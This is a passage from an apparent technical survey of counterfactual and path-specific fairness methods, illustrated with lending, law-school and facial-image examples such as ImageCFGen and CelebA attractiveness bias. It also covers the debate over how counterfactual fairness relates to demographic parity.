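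| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | What remains of LSAT and GPA after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues don't report the error from predicting the same grade for everyone. If the full model's error is only slightly smaller than that, even a 5% to 6% increase may mean losing much of its predictive ability.

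To test for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate each student with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference because sex had a weak effect on LSAT and GPA. This test can show that unawareness isn't enough for fairness if the Level 2 model is right, but it can't show whether the model is right. They defend the approach as the usual way to assess causal methods.

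*CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 paper by Mahajan on a software package, reports the opposite ranking on the same survey. Mahajan's random forest had a counterfactual fairness score of 0.001, which is almost perfect, when it used race. Without race, its score was −0.50, meaning that changing a Black student's race to white raised the predicted grade by 0.50.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of Mahajan's results. The model that included race predicted grades 0.98 higher for white students than for Black students, and Mahajan attributes all of that gap to direct and indirect effects of race. If so, changing Black students' race should raise their predicted grades by about 0.98 on average, not 0.001. Kusner and colleagues' result seems more reliable.

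### Blocking some paths and keeping others

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of race, including any that a lender or court may consider legitimate. Path-specific methods constrain only the effects along chosen paths, such as the 2-point effect through postcode alone.

Nabi and Shpitser proposed training under such a constraint in 2018. As *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains, their method considers only models in which the estimated unfair effect lies within chosen bounds, and selects the one that makes the records most probable. The resulting model describes a "fair world" as close as possible to the real one.

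The fair model is hard to apply to new applicants because their data comes from the real world. If the fair world has no racial pay gap, a Black applicant's actual income doesn't indicate what the same income would in the fair model. Nabi and Shpitser therefore convert each new applicant's data into fair-world data before making a prediction.

Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) similarly corrects individual records. It infers a person's background factors and recalculates the variables on unfair paths as if the person belonged to the reference group. Suppose a lender objects to the effects of unequal pay and the race field but accepts those of postcode. The method would raise the Black applicant's income from 40 to 45 and leave the postcode index at 50. Without the race term, the applicant's score is 45 + 10 = 55. The remaining 7-point gap with the white applicant's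 score of 62 comes entirely from postcode.

Both methods need to estimate path-specific effects, or at least the equations behind them, from records. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) examines when this is possible, given that a dataset may not be a random sample of the population. Nabi and Shpitser ran experiments on the Adult census data, as did Chiappa, but the paper finds that those data don't meet its conditions for guaranteeing that the effects can be determined. The experiments' estimates may still be close to the true effects, but no one can confirm this from the records.

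Which causal paths to remove is a moral and legal judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Kusner and colleagues argue that Berkeley could accept the effect of department choice if we regard that choice as under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects would reject this. A lender could also use a loose version of the argument to defend redlining, because people choose where to live.

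Which causal paths to allow can also depend on the product. A postcode might be a reasonable input for flood insurance but not for a personal loan. Unless a law or regulator has already decided, the developer who draws the graph will probably decide. The developer should at least publish the list of allowed paths so that others can object to it.

### Combining actual and counterfactual predictions

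Several newer methods are designed to keep more accuracy than Kusner and colleagues' method. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, start with the most accurate model available, even if it is unfair. They run it on a person's actual data and on the data the person would have had with the other value of the protected attribute, then average the two predictions, weighting each by the share of the population with that attribute value.

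The Black applicant with an income of 45 would have had an income of 55 had they been white. If the accurate model is 0.02M − 0.1A, the predictions for these two cases are 0.8 and 1.1. With groups of equal size, the fair score is their average, 0.95, and a white applicant with the same U, who earns 55, also gets 0.95. Pope and Sydnor's averaging, described in the section on lending, changes only the race field and not income, so it would give the Black applicant 0.85 and the white applicant 1.05.

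Zhou and colleagues prove that their average is the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor, assuming that race is independent of the background factors U and that each income corresponds to one value of U for a given race. This is because a fair model has to give the same score to a person and to their counterfactual self, and the single number that minimizes squared error for two cases is their weighted average.

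They also calculate the unavoidable increase in squared error, which is the variance of A times the average squared difference that race makes to the expected outcome when U is fixed. If the accurate model in the example is correct, race makes a difference of 0.3 for everyone, and the increase is 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. In the red-car example it is zero, because race has no effect on accidents. Perfect counterfactual fairness therefore reduces accuracy only to the extent that the protected attribute affects the outcome being predicted.

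In practice, the counterfactual income is an estimate. If it is wrong by at most ε and the model's slope is at most L, changing race can alter the averaged prediction by at most Lε on average. With a slope of 0.02 per thousand dollars and errors of up to $5,000, this bound is 0.1 points, a third of the original total effect of 0.3. Even a fairly crude causal model could therefore remove most of the effect, as long as its errors are that small.

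Other methods use estimated counterfactuals at different stages. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train neural networks to learn how a person's mediators would be distributed if their protected attribute were different. They then use these learned distributions in a training penalty that enforces fair predictions.

Guldogan and colleagues work with models that output a set of plausible answers, such as a range of test scores, built to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. For each candidate answer, they measure how badly it fits the person's data under each value of the protected attribute, then take the mean, maximum or minimum of the results. The order of the groups doesn't affect this calculation, so the set is the same whichever group the person belongs to. The method doesn't require retraining and makes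 the sets only modestly larger.

### Matching ranks with optimal transport

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, account for chance when defining counterfactuals. In their running example, a student's homework depends on gender, ability and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. When they imagine the student with a different gender, they keep ability fixed but redraw the chance events. Counterfactual fairness then requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group at each level of ability.

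Their method adjusts a finished model to meet this condition. It ranks a student's prediction among students of the same group and similar ability. It then finds the prediction at that rank in each group and averages these predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose a woman's predicted grade is at the 70th percentile for women of her ability. If the 70th percentile is 60 for women and 66 for men of that ability, and the groups are equally large, her new prediction is 63. A man of that ability at the 70th percentile also gets 63. The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, to keep the new predictions as close as possible to the old ones.

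The method can also remove only part of the unfairness. In the ideal case, averaging the original and the fair prediction leaves a quarter of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the error that full fairness would add. Both fractions are a quarter because both quantities depend on squared distances, and averaging halves the distances.

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the full adjustment on Black and white students in the law-school data. In this table, the original model's value is 1 in every column. "Unfairness at equal ability" and "group gap" are both squared distances between the two groups' predictions, but the group gap does not account for ability.

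| How ability was inferred | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues' causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Kusner and colleagues' causal model | Optimal transport | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Variational autoencoder | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Variational autoencoder | Optimal transport | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

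With the causal model, optimal transport removed about 99% of the unfairness and raised the error by 5%, compared with 9% for predicting from ability alone. Optimal transport raised the error less because it uses information in the grades and test scores that the ability estimate leaves out.

The variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns hidden factors from data, gave lower error but probably worse results. If its estimate of ability were independent of race, as it is supposed to be, a model that predicts from that estimate alone would have almost no gap between the groups, as happened with the causal model. But 69% of the original gap remained, so the estimate must still have contained a good deal of information about race.

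## Facial images: removing the effect of skin colour

Skin colour in a photograph is spread over many pixels, so nobody can change it by typing a different value, as a lender can with the race field on a form. Even a small colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels gives a classifier 49,152 inputs, three for each pixel.

### Why pixel slopes are not enough

A pixel's slope is the rate at which the classifier's logit changes when only that pixel gets brighter. Suppose skin covers 5,000 pixels of a photograph, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a smile classifier has a slope of 0.001 at each of those pixels. Brightening one pixel by 0.2 raises the logit by only 0.0002, but brightening all 5,000 by the same amount raises it by 1, which moves a score of 0.50 to 0.73.

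A gradient penalty could add up the absolute slopes over the skin, using a separate mask for each photograph as Ross and colleagues did. But it would penalize any use of the skin pixels, including those that show a smile, such as creases beside the mouth. A classifier might detect a crease by comparing a dark pixel with the lighter one next to it, with a slope of −1 at the first and +1 at the second. Lightening both equally leaves the score unchanged, so skin colour has no effect through this pair, yet the pair adds 2 to the penalty. A strict penalty would make the classifier ignore much of the smile along with the skin colour.

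A better test changes all the pixels together, as they would change if the person had a different skin colour. It also makes a large change, because a slope describes only the effect of a small one. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, took this approach with a smile classifier. They generated faces that differed in a recognizable characteristic, such as a beard or heavy make-up, and compared the scores instead of ranking pixels by importance.

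### How ImageCFGen alters a face

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) went further and used the altered faces to retrain the classifier. Their method, ImageCFGen, starts with a photograph x, a list a of its attributes (such as black hair or pale skin), and a user-supplied causal graph of those attributes.

1. A network called the encoder turns the photograph and its attributes into a list of numbers, z = E(x, a). Ideally, z contains everything about the picture that the attributes leave out, such as the shape of the face, the pose and the background.
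2. The user changes one or more attributes. The equations of the causal graph then update any attributes that these affect, which gives a new list, a′.
3. A second network, the generator, draws the altered face, G(z, a′).

These are the abduction, action and prediction steps of counterfactual fairness, applied to a picture.

Dash and colleagues compare the altered face with a reconstruction, G(z, a), generated from the same z with the original attributes. Comparing the altered face with the real photograph would mix the effect of skin colour with that of reconstruction errors, because the generator never reproduces the photograph perfectly.

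The second step matters when one attribute affects another. In one experiment, Dash and colleagues assumed that age affects grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline, so making a face older could change all three. But their graph for skin and hair colour has no arrows between the attributes. They criticize two earlier methods, including that of Denton and colleagues, for ignoring causal relationships between attributes. ImageCFGen can model these relationships, but this does not affect its results for skin.

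Dash and colleagues prove that the altered face is a true counterfactual if the encoder, the generator and the attribute equations all match the process that produced the data. The imperfect reconstructions show that this condition doesn't hold exactly. They could check the results for handwritten digits with artificially varied strokes, because they could measure stroke thickness with a formula. The typical error was 0.41 when they set the thickness to values such as 1, 3 or 5. No such check exists for faces, because nobody knows exactly how a person would have looked with a different skin colour.

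### Retraining an attractiveness classifier

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels each. Dash and colleagues trained a network to predict the label "Attractive", then altered 10,000 test images in several ways, leaving out images that already had the attribute in question. For comparison, they also used two ordinary edits, mirroring and brightening.

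| Change to the picture | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightened | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
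| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

The bias is the share of all faces that gain the label "attractive" minus the share that lose it. For blond hair with pale skin, the paper's text states that 74% of the label changes were from "attractive" to "not attractive". This direction is reversed, because the bias in the table is positive, which is possible only if most changes were to "attractive".

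The table has no row for pale skin alone. Comparing each hair colour with and without pale skin suggests that pale skin adds 0.09 to 0.14 to the bias. This estimate is approximate because the rows cover slightly different sets of faces.

To remove the effect, Dash and colleagues continued training the classifier with the loss

BCE(y, f(x)) + λ·MSE(logit of the reconstruction, logit of the altered face).

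Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual loss for yes/no labels, compares the classifier's score f(x) for the real photograph with the label y. MSE is the mean squared difference between the logits for the reconstruction and the altered face, and λ, set to 1 in the paper, is the weight of this penalty. If the reconstruction scores 0.60 and the altered face scores 0.80, the logits are 0.41 and 1.39, and the pair contributes a squared difference of 0.96 to the average. The penalty serves the same purpose as comparing f(1, x) with f(0, x) when the protected attribute is a yes/no field on a form.

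The bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032 for black hair with pale skin, and from 0.154 to 0.012 for brown hair with pale skin. These starting values differ slightly from those in the table, and Dash and colleagues don't explain why. The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 82.6% for the original classifier to 82.3%.

The result for blond hair with pale skin appears only in an appendix and is less impressive. The bias went from 0.077 to −0.041, so it shrank by about half and changed direction. Dash and colleagues treat any bias smaller than 0.05 as insignificant, but they chose that cut-off themselves and it isn't a statistical test. If they again used several thousand faces, −0.041 is too large to be chance, so the retrained classifier probably has a small bias against blond hair with pale skin.

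They also chose as their final model the one with the lowest bias among those with at least 80% accuracy. If they chose it using the same faces as in the final measurement, the reported biases are somewhat too low.

### When flips cancel out

Brightening the picture changed the label of 19.2% of faces, more than any change of hair or skin. About 9.6% of faces gained the label "attractive" and about 9.6% lost it, so the changes nearly cancelled out and the bias was −0.001. If brightness were a protected attribute, the bias would indicate almost no problem, although nearly one person in five would get a different result in a brighter picture.

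Dash and colleagues nevertheless state, as their Proposition 2, that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair. Their proof first rewrites the bias as

P(altered face labelled attractive) − P(reconstruction labelled attractive).

This step is correct, and both of its terms are averages over all faces. The proof's next step, replacing them with the probabilities for one particular face, doesn't follow, because opposite changes can cancel in an average, as they did for the brightened pictures. Counterfactual fairness requires the same result for each person, so a classifier that always gives the same output for the same picture meets it only if no label flips.

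The two shares could be reported separately, as Denton and colleagues do. They count flips in each direction between "not smiling" and "smiling", as well as the net change. They also mention averaging the absolute change in the score, where opposite changes can't cancel, but consider it less relevant to the systematic bias they are looking for.

The total number of flips can also mislead. Mirroring a photograph changes nothing about the person, yet it flipped 7.3% of labels, presumably because many of these faces were close to the threshold, where any small edit can change the label. Brightening the image flipped more labels (19.2%) than changing to black hair and pale skin (18.0%), but the flips from brightening went equally in both directions, whereas 94% of those from the hair and skin change went towards "attractive". An auditor needs the total number of flips, the share in each direction,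 and the flip rate for a harmless edit.

For the retrained classifier, Dash and colleagues report only the bias, although the flip rate would have been easy to include. A bias of 0.032 could mean that 3.2% of faces gained the label and none lost it, or that 10% gained it and 6.8% lost it. The flip rate probably fell along with the bias, because the penalty squares the difference for each pair of pictures, so opposite changes can't cancel during training.

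### What the "Pale Skin" label measures

ImageCFGen learns what pale skin looks like from CelebA's labels, and those labels are unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled the same 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed about pale skin in 237 of them and about attractiveness in 377.

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of pictures in CelebA that show the same face from the same photograph, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. Of these pictures, 492 are labelled pale, and 144 of those (29%) have a duplicate labelled not pale. Some of the labels may therefore describe the picture's lighting or editing instead of the skin.

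The label also identifies only pale skin, so "not pale" includes both lightly tanned and very dark skin. Most people in CelebA are white, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the classifier favoured a pale complexion among mostly light-skinned people. The classifier may well have treated dark-skinned people worse too, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, provide some evidence about a wider range of faces. They added photographs of celebrities from several ethnic groups to CelebA, trained a network to shift faces between Black and white, and sent the results to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. With each step towards white, Clarifai returned "beautiful" more often, by 7.4% of its rate for the midpoint face. The two ends of the range in the training data are two steps apart, so their rates differed by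 about 15%. The rate of Google's "Beauty" label rose by 6% per step. Overall, however, the services responded less to race than to gender, and these labels stood out from a very large number that the services could return.

### Other features that change with the skin

An image generator learns which features tend to appear together, so changing one can change others. When Denton and colleagues added heavy make-up to a face, the hair often changed too, and sometimes a beard disappeared. If the smile score changes after such an edit, either the make-up or the hair could be the cause. Denton and colleagues recommend asking people which differences they see in the altered pictures.

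Dash and colleagues showed 66 people ten pairs of pictures, each with a reconstruction and an altered face, and asked which one was edited. They averaged 5.15 correct answers out of ten, about what guessing would give. This means that the altered faces look no more artificial than the reconstructions. It doesn't show that they look like real photographs, or that only the skin and hair have changed.

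Joo and Kärkkäinen kept only the changes within the skin of the face and pasted the result back into the original photograph, so the hair and background stayed the same. They also held features such as smiling and apparent age fixed. But their edit was meant to change perceived race, so it could alter the shape of the nose or lips as well as the colour of the skin.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, allowed for imperfect edits by measuring what had changed. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and gender. Five people then rated each picture for these features and for others such as age, make-up and facial hair. The researchers could then use regression on the ratings to separate the effect of skin colour from those of the other features. The roughly 520,000 ratings cost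 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total.

They used the generated faces to test two classifiers that predict gender. On real portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia, both classifiers made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all affected them. Almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so errors due to short hair appeared to be due to dark skin. If this is right, a zero-effect constraint on skin colour would have changed little, because these classifiers were using hair.

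The ratings can only correct for features that someone thought to rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed too late that changing an image of a dark-skinned man into one of a woman tended to add earrings, which could help a classifier label the face correctly. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) later applied the approach to face recognition, using 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human ratings. The three research models they tested were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces.

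### Generated faces and real photographs

Results from generated faces may not apply to real ones. Xu, whose study of image-rating models appeared earlier in this report, made the same lightening and darkening edits to generated faces and real photographs. On generated faces, the LAION-Aesthetics model strongly favoured darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211 between the effects of lightening and darkening. On real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, a much weaker preference for lighter skin. A second model's preference also reversed between generated and real faces.

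This is a serious concern for ImageCFGen, which measures bias entirely on generated faces. The penalty also works on generated faces, so a classifier could learn to ignore skin colour in them while still responding to it in real photographs. Dash and colleagues didn't test for this. They describe ImageCFGen as an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment, because it relies on an accurate causal graph and its image generator may fail in unknown ways. Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that skin colour hardly mattered also needs to be checked on real photographs.

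### Measuring skin colour in a picture

An experimenter needs a measure of skin colour to decide how large a change to make and to check that the edit worked. The most common is the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists developed it to describe how mostly white patients' skin reacts to the sun, and it represents darker skin poorly. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the newer Monk scale as covering the world's range of skin tones better. It also cites experiments in which the lighting, camera and background shifted a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on that scale.

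A computer can instead calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from the colour of the skin pixels:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π.

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow the colour is. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45°. *TrustSkin* (2025) classifies skin as light above 55°, medium from 30° to 55°, and dark below 30°.

The angle is measured from the picture, so it depends on the lighting as well as the skin. With b* at 15, a slightly brighter lamp could raise the lightness of the same skin from 58 to 60, which would change its ITA from 28° to 34° and its category from dark to medium. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, reports an attempt to sort pictures by ITA. The researchers abandoned the measure because many of the pictures classed as dark were dark because of shadows, hair, the skin condition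 itself or faults in the image.

Human labels and ITA also disagree because they measure different things. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes a person with very light skin whose ITA of 45.7° suggested Fitzpatrick type I. The annotators chose type II because the person had dark hair and eyes, which matter for a scale based on reactions to the sun. They placed another person in the darkest type, but that person's ITA was more typical of the next lighter type, possibly because the photograph was bright.

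These problems are smaller when an experimenter compares two versions of one photograph, because the lighting and camera are the same in both, so the change in ITA comes from the edit. The problems are much harder to avoid when comparing pictures of different people.

### What newer image editors have improved

Recent image editors can alter a real photograph by following a written instruction, so experimenters no longer have to rely on reconstructed faces. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit 48 photographs of people at work. They made ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders, for 480 pictures in all. They told the editor to keep the clothes, pose, lighting, expression and background the same.

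The edits stayed mostly within the face. The average difference from the comparison picture was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked a subset of the pictures and recognized both the intended race and the intended gender in 97.9% of them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a 2023 editor to change the apparent sex of faces, and human reviewers accepted only 230 of 720 edited pairs from the CelebA dataset and 144 of 632 from the LFW dataset. Those reviewers also checked whether other features had stayed the same, so the gap between their acceptance rates and 97.9% doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

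The newer edits still change things they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues found that 12.1% of the pictures had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. This made little difference to their results on how AI models judge people's income, education and approachability. When they removed those pictures from the approachability test, the pattern of preferences between groups stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94). These changes would matter much more for a smile classifier. Some were only between a neutral and a serious face, but wherever a smile appeared or vanished, the classifier ought to change its label. Penalising it for doing so would train it to ignore smiles.

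Chen and colleagues changed facial features as well as skin tone and allowed the hairstyle to change where necessary, so their pictures test the effect of apparent race. Xu's edit only shifts the lightness of the skin, by up to 15 points, and leaves every pixel outside the skin and its blended edge unchanged, so it can't turn a smile into a frown. But skin also varies in hue, which this edit doesn't reproduce, and Xu acknowledges that changing lightness is not equivalent to changing race. Xu's kind of edit is the better choice for a prior that requires skin colour to have no effect on a smile label. A prior about race would need the broader edit, with people checking that the expression has stayed the same.

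## Whether zero effect makes group results equal

A lender can remove the direct effect of race and still approve white applicants twice as often as Black applicants. It can also approve both groups at the same rate even though race changes the decision for most applicants.

### Three lending rules

This example uses the earlier income model, M = 50 − 10A + U, with U equal to −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability in both groups. One lender approves everyone who earns at least 45. Another adds 10 to Black applicants' incomes and then applies the same cut-off. A third uses a deliberately unreasonable rule, approving white applicants who earn at least 45 and Black applicants who earn less than 45. Each row of the table describes people with the same background factor, and the last three columns show whom each lender approves.

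| U | Income if white | Income if Black | Income only | 10 added for Black applicants | Cut-off reversed for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 40 | 30 | Neither | Neither | Black only |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | White only | Both | Both |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | Both | Both | White only |
| Approval rate, white / Black | | | 67% / 33% | 67% / 67% | 67% / 67% |

The income-only rule has no direct effect of race, but its approval rates are far apart. CREDO's disparate-impact ratios probably reflect the same pattern.

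Adding 10 for Black applicants uses race directly, since it approves a Black applicant who earns 40 and refuses a white applicant who earns the same. That direct effect cancels the effect through income, so nobody's decision would change with their race. The reversed cut-off also gives equal rates, but only because opposite effects on different people cancel, and race would change the decision for two people in three.

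Whether a rule satisfies equalized odds depends on who repays. If people repay exactly when they earn at least 45, the income-only rule makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds even though its approval rates are unequal. The rule that adds 10 would then approve half of the Black applicants who default and none of the white ones. But if people repay exactly when U is at least 0, the rule that adds 10 makes no mistakes, and the income-only rule refuses half of the Black applicants who would repay.

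### When a zero total effect implies equal rates

Let Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁ be the decisions a person would get if they were white and if they were Black. Counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity in three steps.

1. The approval rate among white applicants is P(Ŷ₀ = 1 | A = 0).
2. If race has no effect on their decisions, this equals P(Ŷ₁ = 1 | A = 0), the rate they would have had as Black applicants.
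3. If race is independent of the background factors, white applicants would have fared as Black applicants actually do. The rate therefore equals P(Ŷ₁ = 1 | A = 1), the approval rate among Black applicants.

The argument assumes only that the average effect is zero. When race is independent of the background factors, demographic parity is equivalent to race having zero average total effect on approvals, which is why the reversed cut-off passes.

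For the groups to have equal approval rates, the effect on approvals has to be zero, and a zero average effect on the score isn't enough. In the earlier example where discrimination also compressed Black incomes, the score 0.02M + 0.2A had an average total effect of zero. With the three values of U used here, white applicants score 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 and Black applicants score 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. A lender with a cut-off of 1.15 would approve a third of the white applicants and none of the Black applicants.

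In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues also require that the form determine the background factors exactly. Income bands don't do this. Suppose the lowest band is "under 45". A white applicant who ticks that box must have U = −10, but a Black applicant could have U = −10 or 0. If the lender uses the midpoint, −5, for Black applicants in that band and approves people with an estimated U of at least 0, it again approves 67% of white applicants and 33% of Black applicants.

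The third step fails if race and income share a common cause. For example, the region a family comes from may affect both a person's likely race and, through local wages, their U. Suppose that among Black applicants U is now −10 for half, 0 for a quarter and 10 for a quarter. Adding 10 to their incomes still makes each person's decision independent of their race, but the lender approves 67% of white applicants and only 50% of Black applicants. To equalize the rates, the lender would have to let race affect its decisions.

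Counterfactual fairness permits a lender to use region here, because region is a cause of race and race does not affect it. If that seems unfair, Kusner and colleagues would say the problem is the list of protected attributes, and the lender can add region to it.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two requirements are almost interchangeable. They derive parity from counterfactual fairness much as above. They assume the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, partly because no causal model they knew of had an arrow into the attribute.

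The dispute is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that anyone can turn a predictor with equal group rates into a counterfactually fair one. They rename the predictor's output "the latent variable" and then predict that variable. Since the new predictor uses only the latent variable, changing race does not change its prediction.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that calling a formula's output a "latent variable" doesn't make it a cause that stays fixed when race changes. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, accepts that it implies parity in the basic case, where the predictor uses only background factors that are independent of race. The recipe fails on the reversed cut-off above. The cut-off's decisions are statistically independent of race, so they qualify as a "latent variable", but changing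 an applicant's race would change the decision for two thirds of the applicants.

Silva's own counterexample scores applicants by (X − μ)/σ, where X is the applicant's income and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for their group. If incomes follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also depends on ρ, the correlation between the income a person would have if white and the income they would have if Black. If ρ = 1, a person would get the same score whether white or Black. If ρ = 0.5, a white applicant who scores 1 would have scored only 0.5 on average if Black, with a standard deviation of 0.87. No data can determine ρ, just as no data can determine which of the two income equations compared earlier is correct.

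Equations such as X = A + ε hide this problem because they give each person a single ε whatever their race, which amounts to setting ρ = 1. The score X − A, which satisfies parity, is then also counterfactually fair because it equals ε.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else specifies the causal model. Their theorem assumes the designer can choose the model, so it is much weaker than their title implies. A lender could defend even the reversed cut-off by inventing a background factor to match its decisions.

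Their experiments are better evidence for simple methods. On the law-school data, they compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with two designed only for parity. One rescales predictions within each group, and the other gives a person at the 70th percentile of their group the prediction at the 70th percentile of the whole population.

| Method | Error (RMSE) | Detectable difference between groups |
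|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.881 | Yes |
| Level 3 (what remains after subtracting the effects of race and sex) | 0.908 | Yes |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | No |
| Matching percentiles | 0.921 | No |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | Yes |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | No |

Both simple methods had less error than Level 2 and needed no causal graph. If we assume that people would keep their percentile under a different race, matching percentiles is also counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter say the simple methods were more accurate than all existing ones, but they did not beat Level 3. They also label the model without race and sex "Level 1", and Silva objects that the real Level 1 uses only inputs that race doesn't affect.

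Level 3's group differences show that the remainders it used still varied with race and sex, so they can't be the independent background factors that the three-step argument requires. Silva attributes such failures to a wrong causal model. A lender can run the same check. If a supposedly counterfactually fair model produces unequal rates, either the causal model is wrong or race isn't independent of the background factors.

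The newest contribution to the dispute, by Generali Lince and colleagues, bases its optimal-transport method on demographic parity at each level of ability. They prove that this condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if ability is independent of the protected attribute and can be determined from the recorded data. The reversed cut-off fails this stricter condition because, among people with U = 10, it approves every white applicant and no Black applicants.

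### Biased records and three group criteria

The group criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how bias entered the records, according to Anthis and Veitch (2023) in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. It isn't always demographic parity. Their three cases translate to lending as follows.

- Race affects recorded defaults but not repayment itself, as in the earlier example of measurement bias. A predictor is then counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity.
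- Race and repayment both affect whose files end up in the data. Race is then associated with the background factors, but only through repayment. Among people with the same repayment outcome, a counterfactually fair prediction is independent of race, so the match is equalized odds.
- Race and finances both affect who borrows from this bank. Predictions can then differ between groups, but people with the same prediction are equally likely to repay whatever their race. This property is called calibration.

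These results need strong assumptions. Race can't share a cause with the other variables, and effects can't cancel exactly, which excludes the reversed cut-off. The association between race and repayment must also be "purely spurious", meaning it comes entirely from the bias in the records. This last assumption fails if race lowers income and low income leads to default, as in many accounts of lending discrimination.

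The calibration result is also doubtful for yes/no decisions. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off, one group's approved borrowers may include more borderline applicants and so repay less often, even if every score is right.

Anthis and Veitch tested the theory by adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias to the Adult census data. Their counterfactually fair predictor averages a trained model's predictions over the two values of the attribute, as Pope and Sydnor's method does. Each time, the gap between groups that came closest to zero was the one the theory predicted.

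| Bias added to the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recorded outcomes | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

When the recorded outcomes contained errors, averaging lowered accuracy on the biased records from 82.8% to 77.0% but raised it on unbiased data from 80.3% to 82.0%. This supports the earlier point that a fair model can look worse on biased labels and still be more accurate, although the researchers designed the bias to fit their assumptions.

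### When a causal rule defeats its own aims

A lender or college might accept unequal rates if the rule served its other goals. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that causal rules usually don't. They imagine a college with limited places whose admissions officers all value graduation and diversity but weight diversity differently. They prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version of it is worse by every officer's standards than some other policy that admits no more students.

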